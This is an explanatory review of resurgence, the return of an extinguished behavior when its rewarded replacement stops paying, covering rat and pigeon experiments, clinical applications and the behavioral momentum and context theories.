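# Resurgence: the return of an old behavior when its replacement is no longer rewarded

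## The three-phase experiment and what it shows

Resurgence is an increase in a previously suppressed behavior after conditions worsen for the behavior that replaced it. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Then only a second lever delivers food, and the rat stops pressing the first. When the second lever stops delivering food, the rat presses the first again, although it still delivers none. Psychologists have found the effect in rats, pigeons, fish, monkeys and people. Much of their interest is clinical, because treatments for drug use and severe problem behavior often reward a replacement behavior, and the return of the old one is a relapse. Unwanted behavior might also return in AI systems that developers train toward a replacement instead of penalizing the unwanted behavior, though findings on animals do not automatically apply to neural networks.

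### Rewards, extinction and schedules

The experiments concern operant behavior, behavior that depends on its consequences. Reinforcement, or reward, is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. A treat that leaves behavior unchanged is not a reinforcer, however pleasant it is. Punishment is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent, such as an electric shock for a rat or a loss of points for a student playing a computer game. In extinction, the experimenter stops giving the reward that used to follow the behavior, without adding anything unpleasant, and the behavior declines. The word "extinction" refers to both the procedure and the decline.

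Most of these experiments use a variable-interval (VI) schedule, which rewards the first response after an unpredictable wait, and few reward every response. On VI 10 s, the wait averages 10 seconds, but a given pellet may become available after two seconds or after thirty. The animal cannot tell when a press will produce food, and it tends to respond at a steady rate. Pressing faster produces little extra food because the timer limits the animal to roughly six pellets a minute, so the experimenter can set the rate of reward almost regardless of what the animal does. A VI schedule also makes the start of extinction hard to notice, because the end of all food looks at first like another long wait to a rat used to irregular ones.

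### The three phases

In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) used 49 hungry rats in chambers with two retractable levers and a food tray. Ten of the rats went through the standard procedure in its plain form. In Phase 1, only the target lever was present, and pressing it produced food on a VI 10 s schedule for 25 half-hour sessions. By the end, these rats were pressing it about 47 times a minute. In Phase 2, which lasted 13 daily sessions, the target lever no longer produced food, and a second lever, the alternative, was introduced and produced food on the same schedule. Any press on the target lever also prevented the alternative from producing food for three seconds, so that food could not arrive just after a switch and accidentally reward the old press.

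In Phase 3, neither lever produced a reward. The rats had nearly stopped pressing the target lever by the last session of Phase 2, but they pressed it far more in the first session of Phase 3. The target lever had produced no reward for almost two weeks, and the only change between the two sessions was that the other lever stopped producing rewards too.

*A Comprehensive Systematic Review of Procedures and Analyses* (Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues, 2022) covers 200 experiments published between 1970 and 2020, nearly all of which share the same basic design. In 165 of them, the experimenters tested for resurgence only by completely removing the reward for the alternative behavior. The rest show that a smaller or less frequent reward can also bring the old behavior back, as can punishing the replacement or making it require more effort. The increase in the old behavior is usually temporary,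 and if neither behavior is rewarded, both fade.

Of the 200 experiments, 80 used rats and 59 used pigeons. University students were the subjects in 38 of the 51 experiments on people. Resurgence therefore occurs readily in different species, but most of what researchers know about its details comes from rats and pigeons working for food.

### From regression to resurgence

The idea that old behavior can return predates the three-phase experiment. Sigmund Freud held that people who run into a powerful obstacle fall back on ways of behaving from childhood, which he called regression. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists tried to produce regression in laboratory animals, mostly by punishing them. The modern principle of resurgence assumes less, because it does not include a mechanism or give childhood a special role. Its usual trigger is the loss of a reward.

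Epstein (1985), in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, regarded two experiments by the learning theorist Clark Hull as the clearest early cases. Hull reported in 1934 that rats running down a straight alley for food at first sped up as they neared it. This pattern vanished after a few days of training and came back when Hull withheld the food. In the second experiment, the rats learned to run a 20-foot alley and then a 40-foot one. When the food stopped, they tended to halt at the 20-foot mark, where the shorter run had ended.

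Hull's result is charming but shaky. He averaged hundreds of observations without reporting how much they varied, and he gave no statistics. Many of his rats soon refused to run once the food was gone. Worse, some had tended to stop at the halfway point even while the food was still there. For the experiment to work, that behavior had to be new when the food was removed.

According to Podlesnik and colleagues, the first laboratory report of resurgence was apparently Carey's, in 1951. Carey's rats each had only one bar to press. One group first earned food with single presses and later with pairs of spaced presses, and a second group learned the two patterns in the opposite order. When the food stopped, the more recent pattern declined and the original one returned.

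The design with a separate replacement response goes back to a 1970 paper in *Science* by Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath. Their rats dropped the old response faster when a competing response earned food than under extinction alone. When the experimenters stopped rewarding the competing response, the rats resumed the old one. By the end of the experiment, the rats with a rewarded alternative had made about as many unrewarded responses as the others, but had made them later.

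The same laboratory repeated the comparison in more detail. Rawson, Leitenberg and colleagues (1977), in *Recovery of extinction responding in rats following discontinuation of reinforcement*, trained rats on one lever at VI 30 s for five half-hour sessions. During the next five sessions, that lever gave no reward. One group had a second lever that also gave no reward, while another group had a second lever and earned a pellet for every tenth press on it. In the final five sessions, no lever gave a reward to any group.

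| Mean presses on the old lever | Extinction alone | Extinction with a rewarded alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (old lever pays) | 6,718 | 6,563 |
| Phase 2 (old lever stops paying) | 1,339 | 318 |
| Phase 3 (nothing pays) | 125 | 702 |

The second group more than doubled its pressing between Phase 2 and Phase 3, while the first group's fell by nine-tenths. Still, the second group's 702 presses in Phase 3 were only about a ninth of what the same rats had produced when pressing was rewarded. The 1977 totals also favor the rewarded alternative more than the 1970 totals did. Over the last two phases, there were 1,464 unrewarded presses with extinction alone and 1,020 with the alternative, so some of the early reduction lasted in this case.

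The effect remained little known despite these results. In the early 1980s Epstein checked ten textbooks on learning and behavior and found the principle in none of them. In *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence*, Epstein (2015) describes how he had come across it by accident while working with B. F. Skinner at Harvard. His pigeons pecked at a spot of light because the light reliably came just before food. He and Skinner then presented light and food at unrelated times, and the pecking almost died out over about a dozen sessions. To get rid of the last few pecks, Epstein disconnected the feeder. About ten minutes into the session, one pigeon began pecking the spot continuously and fast, and the other did the same a few minutes later. Epstein checked the equipment, found nothing wrong and telephoned Skinner.

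They published the finding in 1980 without an explanation. Epstein later proposed that the food in the middle stage must have strengthened whatever movements it happened to follow, even though it didn't depend on anything the birds did. In his account, when the food ended, those movements had to fade before the pecking came back. Nobody had recorded the movements, so this was a guess.

In his 1983 experiment, Epstein used a behavior he had chosen instead of relying on a guess. Six pigeons each worked in a chamber with two keys, small discs that register pecks. Pecks on one key earned food on a VI schedule for at least 11 sessions, then earned nothing for one to 12 one-hour sessions. Epstein then introduced an alternative, such as raising the wings or turning around, and rewarded it 20 times before withholding all food. The alternative declined over 21 to 195 seconds, and all six birds went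 back to pecking the key that had earlier earned food. During the ten minutes of observation, the six birds together pecked the other key once.

Unlike in the standard design, these birds had already gone through extinction on the old key before the alternative appeared. This order is useful because it shows that rewarding another behavior twenty times and then stopping was enough to bring back a behavior that extinction had apparently eliminated.

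Another of Epstein's experiments shows when resurgence occurs. A pigeon earned food by pecking the right-hand key of three, on VI 1 min, until Epstein moved the same schedule to the center key. By the tenth one-hour session on the center key, the bird had stopped pecking the right one entirely. Epstein then stopped all food. For 40 minutes the bird pecked hard at the center key and never touched the right. As its pecking at the center began to slow, it turned to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in the last 20 minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never produced food, only seven times in the whole hour. Three other birds also showed the effect.

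### The key that never paid

Those seven pecks matter because extinction makes behavior more variable as well as less frequent. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic demonstration by Antonitis, in which rats could earn food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimeters wide. The rats settled on roughly one spot while food came, but their pokes spread out along the slot when it stopped. An animal that has just lost its reward may therefore press or peck whatever is in reach, and some of those responses will land on the old lever by chance. Researchers can measure this general restlessness with a control response, which is always available but never rewarded. If the target response increases and the control response does not, the animal's history with the target must be part of the reason.

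Benavides and colleagues cite another result that supports the same conclusion. Diaz and colleagues gave rats a row of seven levers and rewarded presses on the middle one only. The rats pressed the middle lever most and pressed the others less the farther they were from the middle. Next, only pulling a chain earned food, and after that nothing did. When lever pressing returned, its spread across the seven levers resembled the spread from the original training, which random searching would not produce.

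The results are less clear in people. Eight adults with no clinical diagnosis touched colored circles on a tablet for points in two-minute sessions. One circle was the target, one was the alternative, and one was a control that never earned points. The adults learned almost immediately which circle earned points, and they stopped touching the target when the points moved to the alternative. But when the points ended altogether, all eight spread their touches over the three circles, and touches to the control increased along with touches to the target. Doubling the length of the original training made no difference. Two of the eight completed 30 sessions of each phase and were still touching all three circles at the end. To test whether habits from using computers explained the results, six more adults did a version with large plastic buttons on a table. Again, they did not consistently press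 the target more than the control.

This result does not meet the usual test for resurgence, but it may not be good evidence against resurgence in people either. The experimenters had told participants to earn as many points as they could and had promised a gift card to the highest scorer. Given those instructions, it makes sense to try every button once the points stop, and that strategy could easily hide any tendency to return to the old response.

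Lattal and Oliver (2020), in *The control response in assessing resurgence*, found across the literature that responding on the control is fairly common in experiments on people and almost absent in experiments on animals. They call the control a compromised tool because both responding on it and ignoring it can be interpreted in more than one way. A person may touch a circle that never earned a reward in the experiment because hundreds of similar buttons have done something outside it. A pigeon may ignore the control key because it has had dozens of hours to learn that pecking it earns nothing, and in that case its pecks on the key understate how restless it has become.

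An imperfect control is still better than none, but Podlesnik and colleagues found a never-rewarded response in only 73 of their 200 experiments (36.5 percent). In 67 experiments, the researchers concluded that resurgence had occurred because the target response increased, but did not specify what it had increased over. Six experiments used a different control, a condition that skipped Phase 1, so that the target response had never been rewarded. If the response still increases in Phase 3 in that condition, past reward cannot be the reason.

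### Other ways an old behavior comes back

A control response can distinguish resurgence from general variability, but not from other kinds of relapse, which also favor the previously rewarded behavior. These differ in their triggers. In spontaneous recovery, an extinguished behavior returns simply after time away from the situation. In renewal, the surroundings change, as when a rat that stopped pressing in a chamber with a white floor starts again in the black-floored chamber where it first learned to press. In reinstatement, the behavior returns after the original reward, or something closely tied to it, reappears without the animal having to earn it. In reacquisition, the old behavior recovers because it is rewarded again, often faster than it was first learned. An extinction burst is a brief surge in a behavior just after its own reward stops, before the behavior has faded at all.

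Spontaneous recovery is the hardest of these to rule out, because it can occur in any experiment that runs over several days. Researchers can control for it with a comparison group that gets the same extinction over the same days but no rewarded alternative. Rawson and colleagues had such a group. Its presses on the old lever kept falling through Phase 3, while those of the rats that had just lost a rewarded alternative rose. The same amount of time passed for both groups, so time cannot explain the gap between them. The cause of the gap is disputed, and the three main theories differ over whether the rewarded alternative suppressed the old behavior, changed the context or was simply valued more highly.

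### When the return is useful

For an animal in a changing environment, it is often reasonable to try what used to work. Experimenters who call the target "problem behavior" are thinking of a patient, but nothing in the procedure makes the old behavior a bad one. Epstein's everyday example is a doorknob that has always turned and now does not. People turn it harder, lift it, push it down, pound on the door, kick it and shout for help, all of which have opened doors before. In 1985 he suggested that artificial intelligence programs might fail as models of human intelligence because they left out resurgence.

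Epstein's best evidence came from pigeons solving a problem. One bird had learned to push a small flat box toward a green target on the wall of a round chamber. He and a colleague then gave it a metal plate to peck for food. The plate was several inches behind a clear plastic wall, so the bird had to stretch its head under the wall to reach it. The box stood nearby, but pushing it earned nothing, and the bird left it alone for at least five daily sessions. Then they moved the plate just out of reach. The pigeon stretched toward it repeatedly and scraped its feet on the floor. After about 30 seconds it pecked weakly at the box. At 90 seconds it pushed the box straight to the wall, worked it underneath and shoved it against the plate, then pecked at the box as though it were an extension of its beak.

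No one had trained the bird to push anything toward the plate or under a wall. Epstein attributed its first contact with the box to resurgence. Pecking the plate had stopped working, and an older behavior that had once been rewarded came back. Resurgence explains why the bird returned to the box but not why it pushed the box in the direction it did. Epstein used other principles to explain the direction. The original report also described only one pigeon, though two more later did much the same.

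Epstein has since turned the effect into a classroom exercise. An audience shouts "Yes!" to steer a volunteer, step by step, toward some odd act such as raising and lowering a window shade, and then falls silent. The volunteer repeats the last step several times, slows down, looks confused, and then runs back through most of the earlier steps in roughly reverse order. After a while new acts appear among the old ones, such as opening the window, and some of these combine earlier movements. The exercise has no control condition, and the volunteer knows that the audience wants something.

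## The view that a rewarded replacement only suppresses the old behavior

Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath, who introduced the separate replacement response in 1970, suspected that the replacement kept their rats from performing the old behavior but did not weaken it. This is called the response prevention hypothesis. On this account, a rat learns that a lever no longer produces rewards by pressing it and getting nothing. If a second lever produces plenty of rewards, the rat soon switches to it and presses the old one so little that it hardly learns this. When the second lever stops producing rewards, the rat goes back to the first and makes the unrewarded presses it had skipped.

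The idea came from research on punishment. Rats that receive shocks for a response during extinction often resume it when the shocks stop. Estes and Skinner proposed that the shocks had kept the rats from making the response and learning that it no longer produced food. Azrin and Holz thought the shocks worked as a signal instead. If an animal has received shocks only while food was unavailable, it may take the end of the shocks as a sign that food is available again. Rawson and colleagues applied both explanations to resurgence and set out to decide between them.

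### Tests of response prevention

Their first experiment had a group with plain extinction, a group with a rewarded alternative, and two groups that could not press at all during Phase 2. One of these last two groups spent the usual five sessions in a chamber with no levers. The other stayed out of the chamber and was only handled and weighed for 30 seconds a day. If a rewarded alternative works by keeping rats off the old lever, ending its reward should produce about as much pressing as giving the rats in the last two groups their levers back.

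In Phase 3, the rats that had spent Phase 2 without levers pressed the old lever 596 times on average, and the rats that had stayed out of the chamber pressed it 704 times. Neither average differed reliably from the 702 presses of the rats that had lost a rewarded alternative, and both were far above the 125 presses after plain extinction.

Rawson and colleagues acknowledged that similar totals could have different causes. The rats with a rewarded alternative had made 318 unrewarded presses in Phase 2, while the two groups without levers had made none. If unrewarded pressing is what weakens a response, those presses should have reduced the rats' later pressing somewhat, yet they pressed about as much as the others. With only ten rats in a group, a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed.

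Rawson and colleagues tested the signal explanation in their second experiment. Half of the rats earned food on both levers from the start, so the second lever gave food both while the first was rewarded and while it was under extinction. The researchers reasoned that this food could not signal extinction and that losing it should not bring the old response back. The old response did return, and they rejected the signal explanation. Among rats with a rewarded alternative, those trained on both levers made 13 percent of their Phase 1 and Phase 3 presses on the old lever during Phase 3, compared with 5 percent for those trained on one.

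That conclusion was premature, because the rats trained on both levers had been earning food on two VI 30 s schedules at once. When extinction began on the first lever, they lost about half of their food, and they could have used the lower rate as a signal that conditions had changed. The signal explanation later returned in a broader form as context theory.

The evidence is less favorable to response prevention. *Context change explains resurgence after the extinction of operant behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) describes a group of rats that made an average of 597 unrewarded presses in the first session of Phase 2 alone. These rats had ample opportunity to learn that pressing was no longer rewarded, but they still showed strong resurgence. In another experiment, by Winterbauer and Bouton, rats rewarded for pressing a second lever on a VI 30 s schedule gave up the old lever more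 slowly than rats given only extinction. They made more unrewarded presses as a result, and still pressed the old lever more than the other group when the alternative reward ended.

Epstein's results with pigeons pose the same problem, because the birds had gone through extinction on the old key before any alternative could interfere. Trask and colleagues allow response prevention a small role when the replacement earns rewards so fast that the animal has little time for anything else.

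### Mass and velocity

Behavioral momentum theory keeps the idea that a rewarded alternative suppresses the old behavior, but adds that the same rewards also make the old behavior harder to get rid of.

The theory takes its name from a comparison with physics, where a heavy object is harder to stop than a light one moving at the same speed. In *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018) explain that the rate of a behavior corresponds to velocity and the rate of reward to mass. Two behaviors can therefore occur equally often but differ in how well they withstand disruption.

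The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which an animal works under two signals, such as a red light and a green one, that are paired with different rates of food. The experimenter then disrupts the behavior, for example by feeding the animal before the session. The behavior decreases less under the signal that was paired with more food. In 1990, Nevin and colleagues added food that did not depend on the behavior under one of two signals, while the behavior itself earned the same amount under both. The behavior became more persistent under the signal with the added food.

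Even a different kind of reward can make a behavior more persistent. Free milk made rats' lever pressing for food more persistent, and free food did the same for lever pressing for alcohol. Momentum theorists conclude that the rate of a behavior depends on what the behavior earns, while its persistence depends on all the rewards received in that setting.

Shahan and Sweeney (2011), in *A model of resurgence based on behavioral momentum theory*, applied this reasoning to the three-phase experiment. Food for the alternative disrupts the target. But the food also arrives where the animal used to perform the target, so it adds to the total food that makes the target persistent. When the food stops, the disruption ends at once and the added persistence remains.

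If the theory is right, functional communication training, a common treatment, makes problem behavior more persistent even as it reduces it. Suppose a child hits himself because it gets adults' attention. A therapist stops responding to the hitting and teaches the child to hand over a picture card for attention instead. The hitting usually drops fast. According to the theory, though, every reward for the card makes the hitting more persistent, because it adds to the rewards the child receives in the treatment room. This would show only when the card stops working, such as when a parent is on the telephone and doesn't respond to it.

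### The equation

Shahan and Sweeney expressed the two effects in an equation. Fisher and colleagues use a version that Nevin and Shahan adapted for clinicians:

B_t/B_0 = 10^(−t(c + d r + p R_a)/(r + R_a)^0.5)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| B_t/B_0 | Rate of the target in session t of extinction, as a proportion of its rate before extinction | To be calculated |
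| t | Number of sessions since extinction of the target began, counting the current one | 5 or 6 |
| r | Rewards per hour in the setting before extinction | 120 |
| R_a | Rewards per hour for the alternative | 120 |
| c | Disruption from breaking the link between the target and its reward | 1 |
| d | Disruption from the disappearance of the original rewards, for each unit of r | 0.001 |
| p | Disruption from the alternative rewards, for each unit of R_a | 0.05 |
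| 0.5 | How strongly past rewards protect the behavior | Fixed |

The original model uses the letter k in place of p. The terms on top of the fraction reduce the target behavior, and their effect grows with each session because t multiplies all of them. The terms on the bottom protect the behavior. The power of 0.5 is a square root, so four times as much past reward gives only twice as much protection.

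R_a on the top of the equation stands for a disturbance that exists only while the animal is receiving alternative rewards, so it becomes zero when they stop. R_a also appears on the bottom, where it stands for the setting's history of reward, which stopping the rewards does not change. Similarly, r, which stands for the original reward, keeps its old value throughout extinction even though the target behavior earns nothing. *Behavioral momentum and resurgence* (Sweeney and Shahan, 2013) also keeps the bottom R_a at its full value during sessions without alternative reward.

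With the values in the table, the top of the fraction in session 5 of treatment is 5 × (1 + 0.12 + 6), or 35.6. The bottom is the square root of 240, about 15.5. Ten to the power of −2.3 is 0.005, so the target occurs at half a percent of its original rate. In session 6 the alternative reward stops, which removes the 6 in the brackets. The top drops to 6 × 1.12, or 6.72, while the bottom stays at 15.5, and the target rises to 37 percent of its original rate. With plain extinction, there was never an alternative reward, so the bottom is only the square root of 120.

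| Session | Plain extinction | With alternative reward in sessions 1 to 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 37% |

Most of the jump in session 6 comes from lifting the suppression. If alternative reward only suppressed the target, removing it would still raise the target from 0.5 to 24 percent, the level it would have reached under plain extinction. The additional 13 points come from strengthening, which R_a in the denominator represents. Without that term, the model could not explain the results of Rawson and colleagues, because lifting the suppression could at most return the target to the plain-extinction level, and their rats went far above it.

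The term with d explains why animals rewarded for every response often give up sooner in extinction than animals rewarded only now and then. This older finding seems to contradict the idea that richer settings make behavior persistent. In the equation, a high r protects the target behavior from disruption but also makes the end of reward more disruptive. With plain extinction and the values above, persistence increases with r up to 1,000 rewards an hour and declines beyond that.

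### Predictions that can fail

At the reward rates common in these experiments, the model predicts that lowering either reward rate reduces resurgence and that extending treatment reduces it much more. In the example, cutting the alternative reward from 120 to 30 an hour lowers the target's return in session 6 from 37 to 28 percent of its original rate. Cutting the original reward to 30 an hour instead lowers it to 31 percent. After 20 sessions with the alternative, the target returns to only 3 percent.

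Leaner alternative reward also suppresses the target behavior less. At 30 rewards an hour, the target is still at 8.5 percent in session 5, compared with 0.5 percent at the richer rate. A therapist using the leaner rate would accept more hitting now in exchange for less later. A lean schedule could also make the replacement less persistent, which matters because a therapist wants a child to keep asking for things even when some requests go unanswered. Nevin, Mace and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of signaled and unsignaled alternative reinforcement on persistence and relapse*, note that many studies have found behavior to be more persistent after frequent rewards.

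Fisher and colleagues made all three changes together for four young people with autism and saw less resurgence than after the usual treatment, but they could not tell which change had helped. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, compared the changes, alone and combined, across 24 clinical data sets. Rewarding the target behavior less often and combining all three changes helped most, while rewarding the alternative less often and treating for longer made no appreciable difference. Clinicians still draw on behavioral momentum theory, and *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* (2025) reviews it alongside a rival model based on choice.

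Sweeney and Shahan tested the role of time directly. Twelve pigeons pecked a key for food on a VI 60 s schedule for ten sessions. For the next three days, only pecks on a second key produced food, on a VI 30 s schedule, and then neither key produced food for three days. The experimenters repeated these six days, still without rewarding the first key. Because t keeps growing, the model predicts a smaller return the second time. Pecking on the first key averaged about 8 pecks a minute in the first test and under 3 in the second. If the experimenters had retrained the birds on the first key between tests, t would have gone back to zero and the model would have predicted a full return, roughly what earlier studies with retraining had found.

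The equation accounted for 99 percent of the variance in these data, with only c and k free to vary. This is weaker support than it seems, because the equation starts at 100 percent of the original rate by definition, and most of the variation is the drop from 66 pecks a minute to almost none, which many equations for extinction could reproduce. For the first test, the fitted equation gives an average of about 11 percent of the original rate, and the birds averaged 12. For the second test, it gives less than 1 percent, and the birds averaged 4. Two of the twelve birds produced most of the second return, so the underestimate may be due more to those birds than to a flaw in the equation.

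In a second experiment, the same pigeons received no alternative reward in the sixth session of extinction. This was their first such session in one condition and their third in the other, but they pecked the old key about twice a minute in both. Earlier sessions without the alternative reward seemed to make no difference by then, which supports the model's use of elapsed sessions. Sweeney and Shahan conceded that a difference would have been hard to detect with so little pecking left.

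### Objections and replies

The prediction about time has also failed. Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton gave separate groups of rats 4, 12 or 36 sessions of extinction with a rewarded alternative, and the groups showed about the same amount of resurgence. Sweeney and Shahan replied that rats given longer treatment also earned food at a higher rate, because every tenth press on the alternative lever earned food and rats with more practice pressed faster. From the published graphs, they estimated an average of 3.41 rewards a minute for the group with the shortest treatment and 5.30 for the group with the longest. A higher reward rate should increase resurgence, which might have canceled out the reduction expected from more time.

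The arithmetic does not support this reply, because the extra rewards offset only a small part of the extra time. The rewards grew by about half, but the equation takes a square root, so the bottom of the fraction could grow by a quarter at most, while t at the test went from 5 to 37. If the original reward was 120 an hour and c and d have the values in the example, the equation predicts a return to 49 percent of the original rate after the short treatment and about 1 percent after the long one. Sweeney and Shahan also suggested, more plausibly, that longer extinction might reliably reduce resurgence only when researchers compare the same animals at different times.

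A deeper problem is choosing a value for R_a when the rate of alternative reward changes during treatment. The original model used the rate at the end of Phase 2. Trask and colleagues describe an experiment in which pressing the alternative lever produced a reward only after a rat had stayed off the old lever for 45 seconds. The rats received few rewards at first and many more later, and by the end they were receiving about as many as rats that had been rewarded at a high rate throughout. The original model therefore predicts equal resurgence in the two groups, but the rats under the 45-second rule showed less. Rats that received the same rewards at the same times without having to obey the rule also showed less, so the pattern of rewards was responsible.

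Sweeney and Shahan had suggested using the average rate over the whole phase in such cases. Schepers and Bouton then ran an experiment whose results neither version of the model can explain. Over eight sessions, the alternative schedule went from VI 10 s to VI 1,200 s for one group and from VI 1,200 s to VI 10 s for another. The average rate was the same for both, so the revised version predicts equal resurgence. But the rats whose rewards became rarer showed none, while those whose rewards became more frequent showed some, though less than rats that had stayed on VI 10 s. The original version can't explain the difference between these last two groups, because both finished on VI 10 s.

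An average weighted toward recent sessions would put the three groups in the right order. Sweeney and Shahan had acknowledged that nobody knew whether the latest rate, the earliest or some average mattered most. But the theory does not specify the weights, and a researcher who chose them after seeing the results would be fitting the data instead of predicting it.

Some of the most damaging evidence comes from the theory's own developers. Nevin and colleagues, who included Shahan and Sweeney, trained seven pigeons with rich and lean rewards for the target. After rich training, six of the seven birds showed more resurgence when the alternative had also paid richly, as the model predicts. After lean training, only two did. Worse for the theory, resurgence was greater overall after lean training than after rich training. When the team repeated the lean condition with a signal that marked when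 alternative rewards were available, resurgence again increased with the rate of those rewards. This result supports the prediction about alternative reward in one arrangement, but it does not explain why leaner training had made the target more likely to return.

The equation also leaves out the kind of reward. Suppose rats earn grain pellets for the target and sugar pellets for the alternative, and during the test the experimenter gives them free grain pellets as often as they had been earning sugar ones. The rate of reward has not changed, so according to the equation the disruption should continue and the target should remain suppressed. Context theorists expect the target to return, because the rats learned not to press the old lever while they were getting sugar.

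## The view that extinction is tied to the context in which it was learned

According to context theory, an animal learns during extinction to hold a behavior back, but it also keeps what it learned when that behavior earned rewards. Mark Bouton, Sydney Trask and their colleagues at the University of Vermont argue that what the animal learns during extinction depends heavily on the context. On their account, the rewards for a replacement behavior are part of that context. When the experimenter stops those rewards, the context changes and the old behavior returns.

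### A change of room

The model case for this view is renewal, the return of an extinguished behavior in different surroundings. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press a lever for food on a VI 30 s schedule, extinguished the pressing, and then tested the rats both in the chamber where extinction took place and in a different one. Chambers in this kind of research differ in how they look, smell and feel underfoot. Rats that had learned to press in chamber A and stopped in chamber B pressed again when returned to A, although the lever still gave no food.

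Trask and colleagues point out that pressing also recovers in chambers where the rats have never earned food. This happens when rats go from chamber B to an unfamiliar chamber C, and when they learn to press and then stop in A before entering B for the first time. The food that rats used to get in chamber A cannot explain these recoveries, so leaving the place where extinction happened must be enough to bring pressing back.

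The explanation only works if the original training carries over to new places better than extinction does. If both weakened equally, a rat in a new chamber would be less inclined to press but also less inclined to hold back. Bouton and Trask (2015), in *Role of the discriminative properties of the reinforcer in resurgence*, accept that a change of context can weaken both, but conclude that it weakens extinction more.

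The behavior that returns can also keep its original form. Benavides and colleagues gave rats five levers and rewarded presses on the middle one. Extinction in a second chamber made the rats' choice of lever more variable. When the rats returned to the first chamber, their choices became less variable, and most of the rats again spread their presses much as they had in training.

### Rewards as part of the context

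Hunger, mood and the effects of a drug can all act as contexts. Rewards can too. In a 1993 experiment that Trask and colleagues describe, Bouton's group taught rats that food followed a tone. Some rats also received extra food between tones during training but not during extinction, while others received it only during extinction. In a later test, extra food made the first set of rats respond more to the tone and the second set respond less. Its effect depended on whether the rats had received it when the tone led to food or when it did not.

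In a resurgence experiment, the rat learns to stop pressing the old lever while it is getting pellets from the new one. When those pellets stop, it is in much the same position as a rat that has moved from chamber B to chamber C. It is no longer in the conditions in which it learned to stop, so it presses the old lever again.

This reasoning also counters Rawson and colleagues, who argued that food available from the start could not signal extinction. Rats that learn to press and later stop in the same chamber start pressing again in a new one, even though the first chamber, like the food, was present before extinction began.

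If the theory is right, an experimenter should be able to reduce resurgence by keeping part of the treatment context in place during the test, or by making treatment more like the test.

### Keeping the treatment context in place

Bouton and Trask used two kinds of food pellet, grain and sugar, to test whether rats respond to the kind of reward or only to its rate. Their 24 rats earned one kind on the old lever for 12 sessions, on a VI 30 s schedule. For the next 12 sessions, the old lever gave nothing and a new lever gave the other kind on the same schedule. Half the rats had grain first and half had sugar first. In the test, neither lever gave food. Eight rats received no pellets, eight received free pellets of the kind they had earned on the old lever, and eight received free pellets of the kind they had earned on the new one. The free pellets arrived every 30 seconds on average, whatever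 the rats did.

| Free pellets during the test | Presses per minute on the old lever, last 5 minutes of Phase 2 | First 5 minutes of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Phase 1 kind | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Phase 2 kind | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Behavioral momentum theory predicts that either kind of pellet would suppress the old behavior, but only the kind the rats had received during extinction did so. Competition from the new lever cannot explain the difference, since all three groups pressed it at similar rates, between 27 and 36 times a minute.

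The groups were small, however, and the result is less secure than it looks in the table. The difference between the groups' increases narrowly missed statistical significance over the first 15 minutes of the test. It was significant in the first five minutes, but even then the rats that received pellets in Phase 2 did not press reliably less than the rats that received none.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Cues Associated with Alternative Reinforcement During Extinction Can Attenuate Resurgence*, Trask (2018) describes an experiment in which rats also earned a third kind of reward with the replacement behavior, but not while the old behavior was under extinction. Free deliveries of this reward did not reduce resurgence, but free deliveries of the reward earned during extinction did. Rewards can also offset a change of chamber. In experiments that Trask and colleagues review,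 rats learned to press in chamber A, then stopped pressing in chamber B while free pellets arrived. When they returned to A, they pressed less if the same free pellets arrived there too. In chamber B, taking the pellets away was enough to bring some pressing back.

A sound that accompanied the food can also reduce resurgence. Trask played a two-second tone with every pellet that 16 rats earned on the new lever. In a later test without food, the rats pressed the old lever less when the new lever still produced the tone than when it produced nothing. In another experiment, a combined tone and light reduced resurgence only if it had accompanied the pellets, perhaps because rats stop attending to a cue that predicts nothing.

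Two results in *Cues Associated with Alternative Reinforcement can Attenuate Resurgence* (Trask, 2017) count against the idea that the tone worked as a small reward that kept the rats at the new lever. In one test, 24 rats received food pellets with two cues, a tone and a light. One cue accompanied pellets in sessions when the old lever was present but gave no food, and the other accompanied pellets in sessions when the old lever was absent. Only the first cue reduced resurgence, although both had been paired with the same food. In a separate test, rats pulled a chain no more often when it produced the cue than when it produced nothing.

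### Making treatment more like the test

Rats that rarely receive rewards during treatment get practice at not pressing the old lever in conditions close to those of the test. In another experiment, Bouton and Trask trained 32 rats on VI 30 s and then divided them into four groups of eight. During ten sessions of extinction on the old lever, the new lever gave pellets on VI 30, 60, 90 or 120 s, depending on the group. In the test, pressing on the old lever rose in the VI 30 s and VI 60 s groups but did not rise reliably in the other two.

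Momentum theory makes the same prediction, so this experiment does not favor either theory. The results also fit both theories less well than Bouton and Trask suggest. Both theories predict the most resurgence after the richest schedule. Bouton and Trask describe a linear decline in resurgence as rewards became rarer, but their statistics imply that pressing increased by about 2.6 presses a minute after VI 30 s and 4.6 after VI 60 s.

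Changing the reward rate during treatment separates the theories better. Schepers and Bouton found less resurgence whether rewards had become rarer or more frequent. Context theory explains this because both groups had learned to hold back the old behavior while rewards were rare. It also explains why resurgence fell more when rewards became rarer, since those rats had the sessions with the fewest rewards just before the test, making the final change smaller. Shahan and colleagues confirm that on/off training, which includes whole sessions without reward for the replacement, also reduces resurgence.

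### Two changes at once

Context theorists also treat the passage of time as a change of context, which is how they explain spontaneous recovery. A delay combined with the loss of alternative reward should therefore bring back more of the old behavior than either does alone. If the combination had no more effect than one of them, that would be some evidence against the theory, unless responding had already reached its ceiling. The theory does not specify how two changes combine, so it is consistent with a joint effect equal to, larger than or somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

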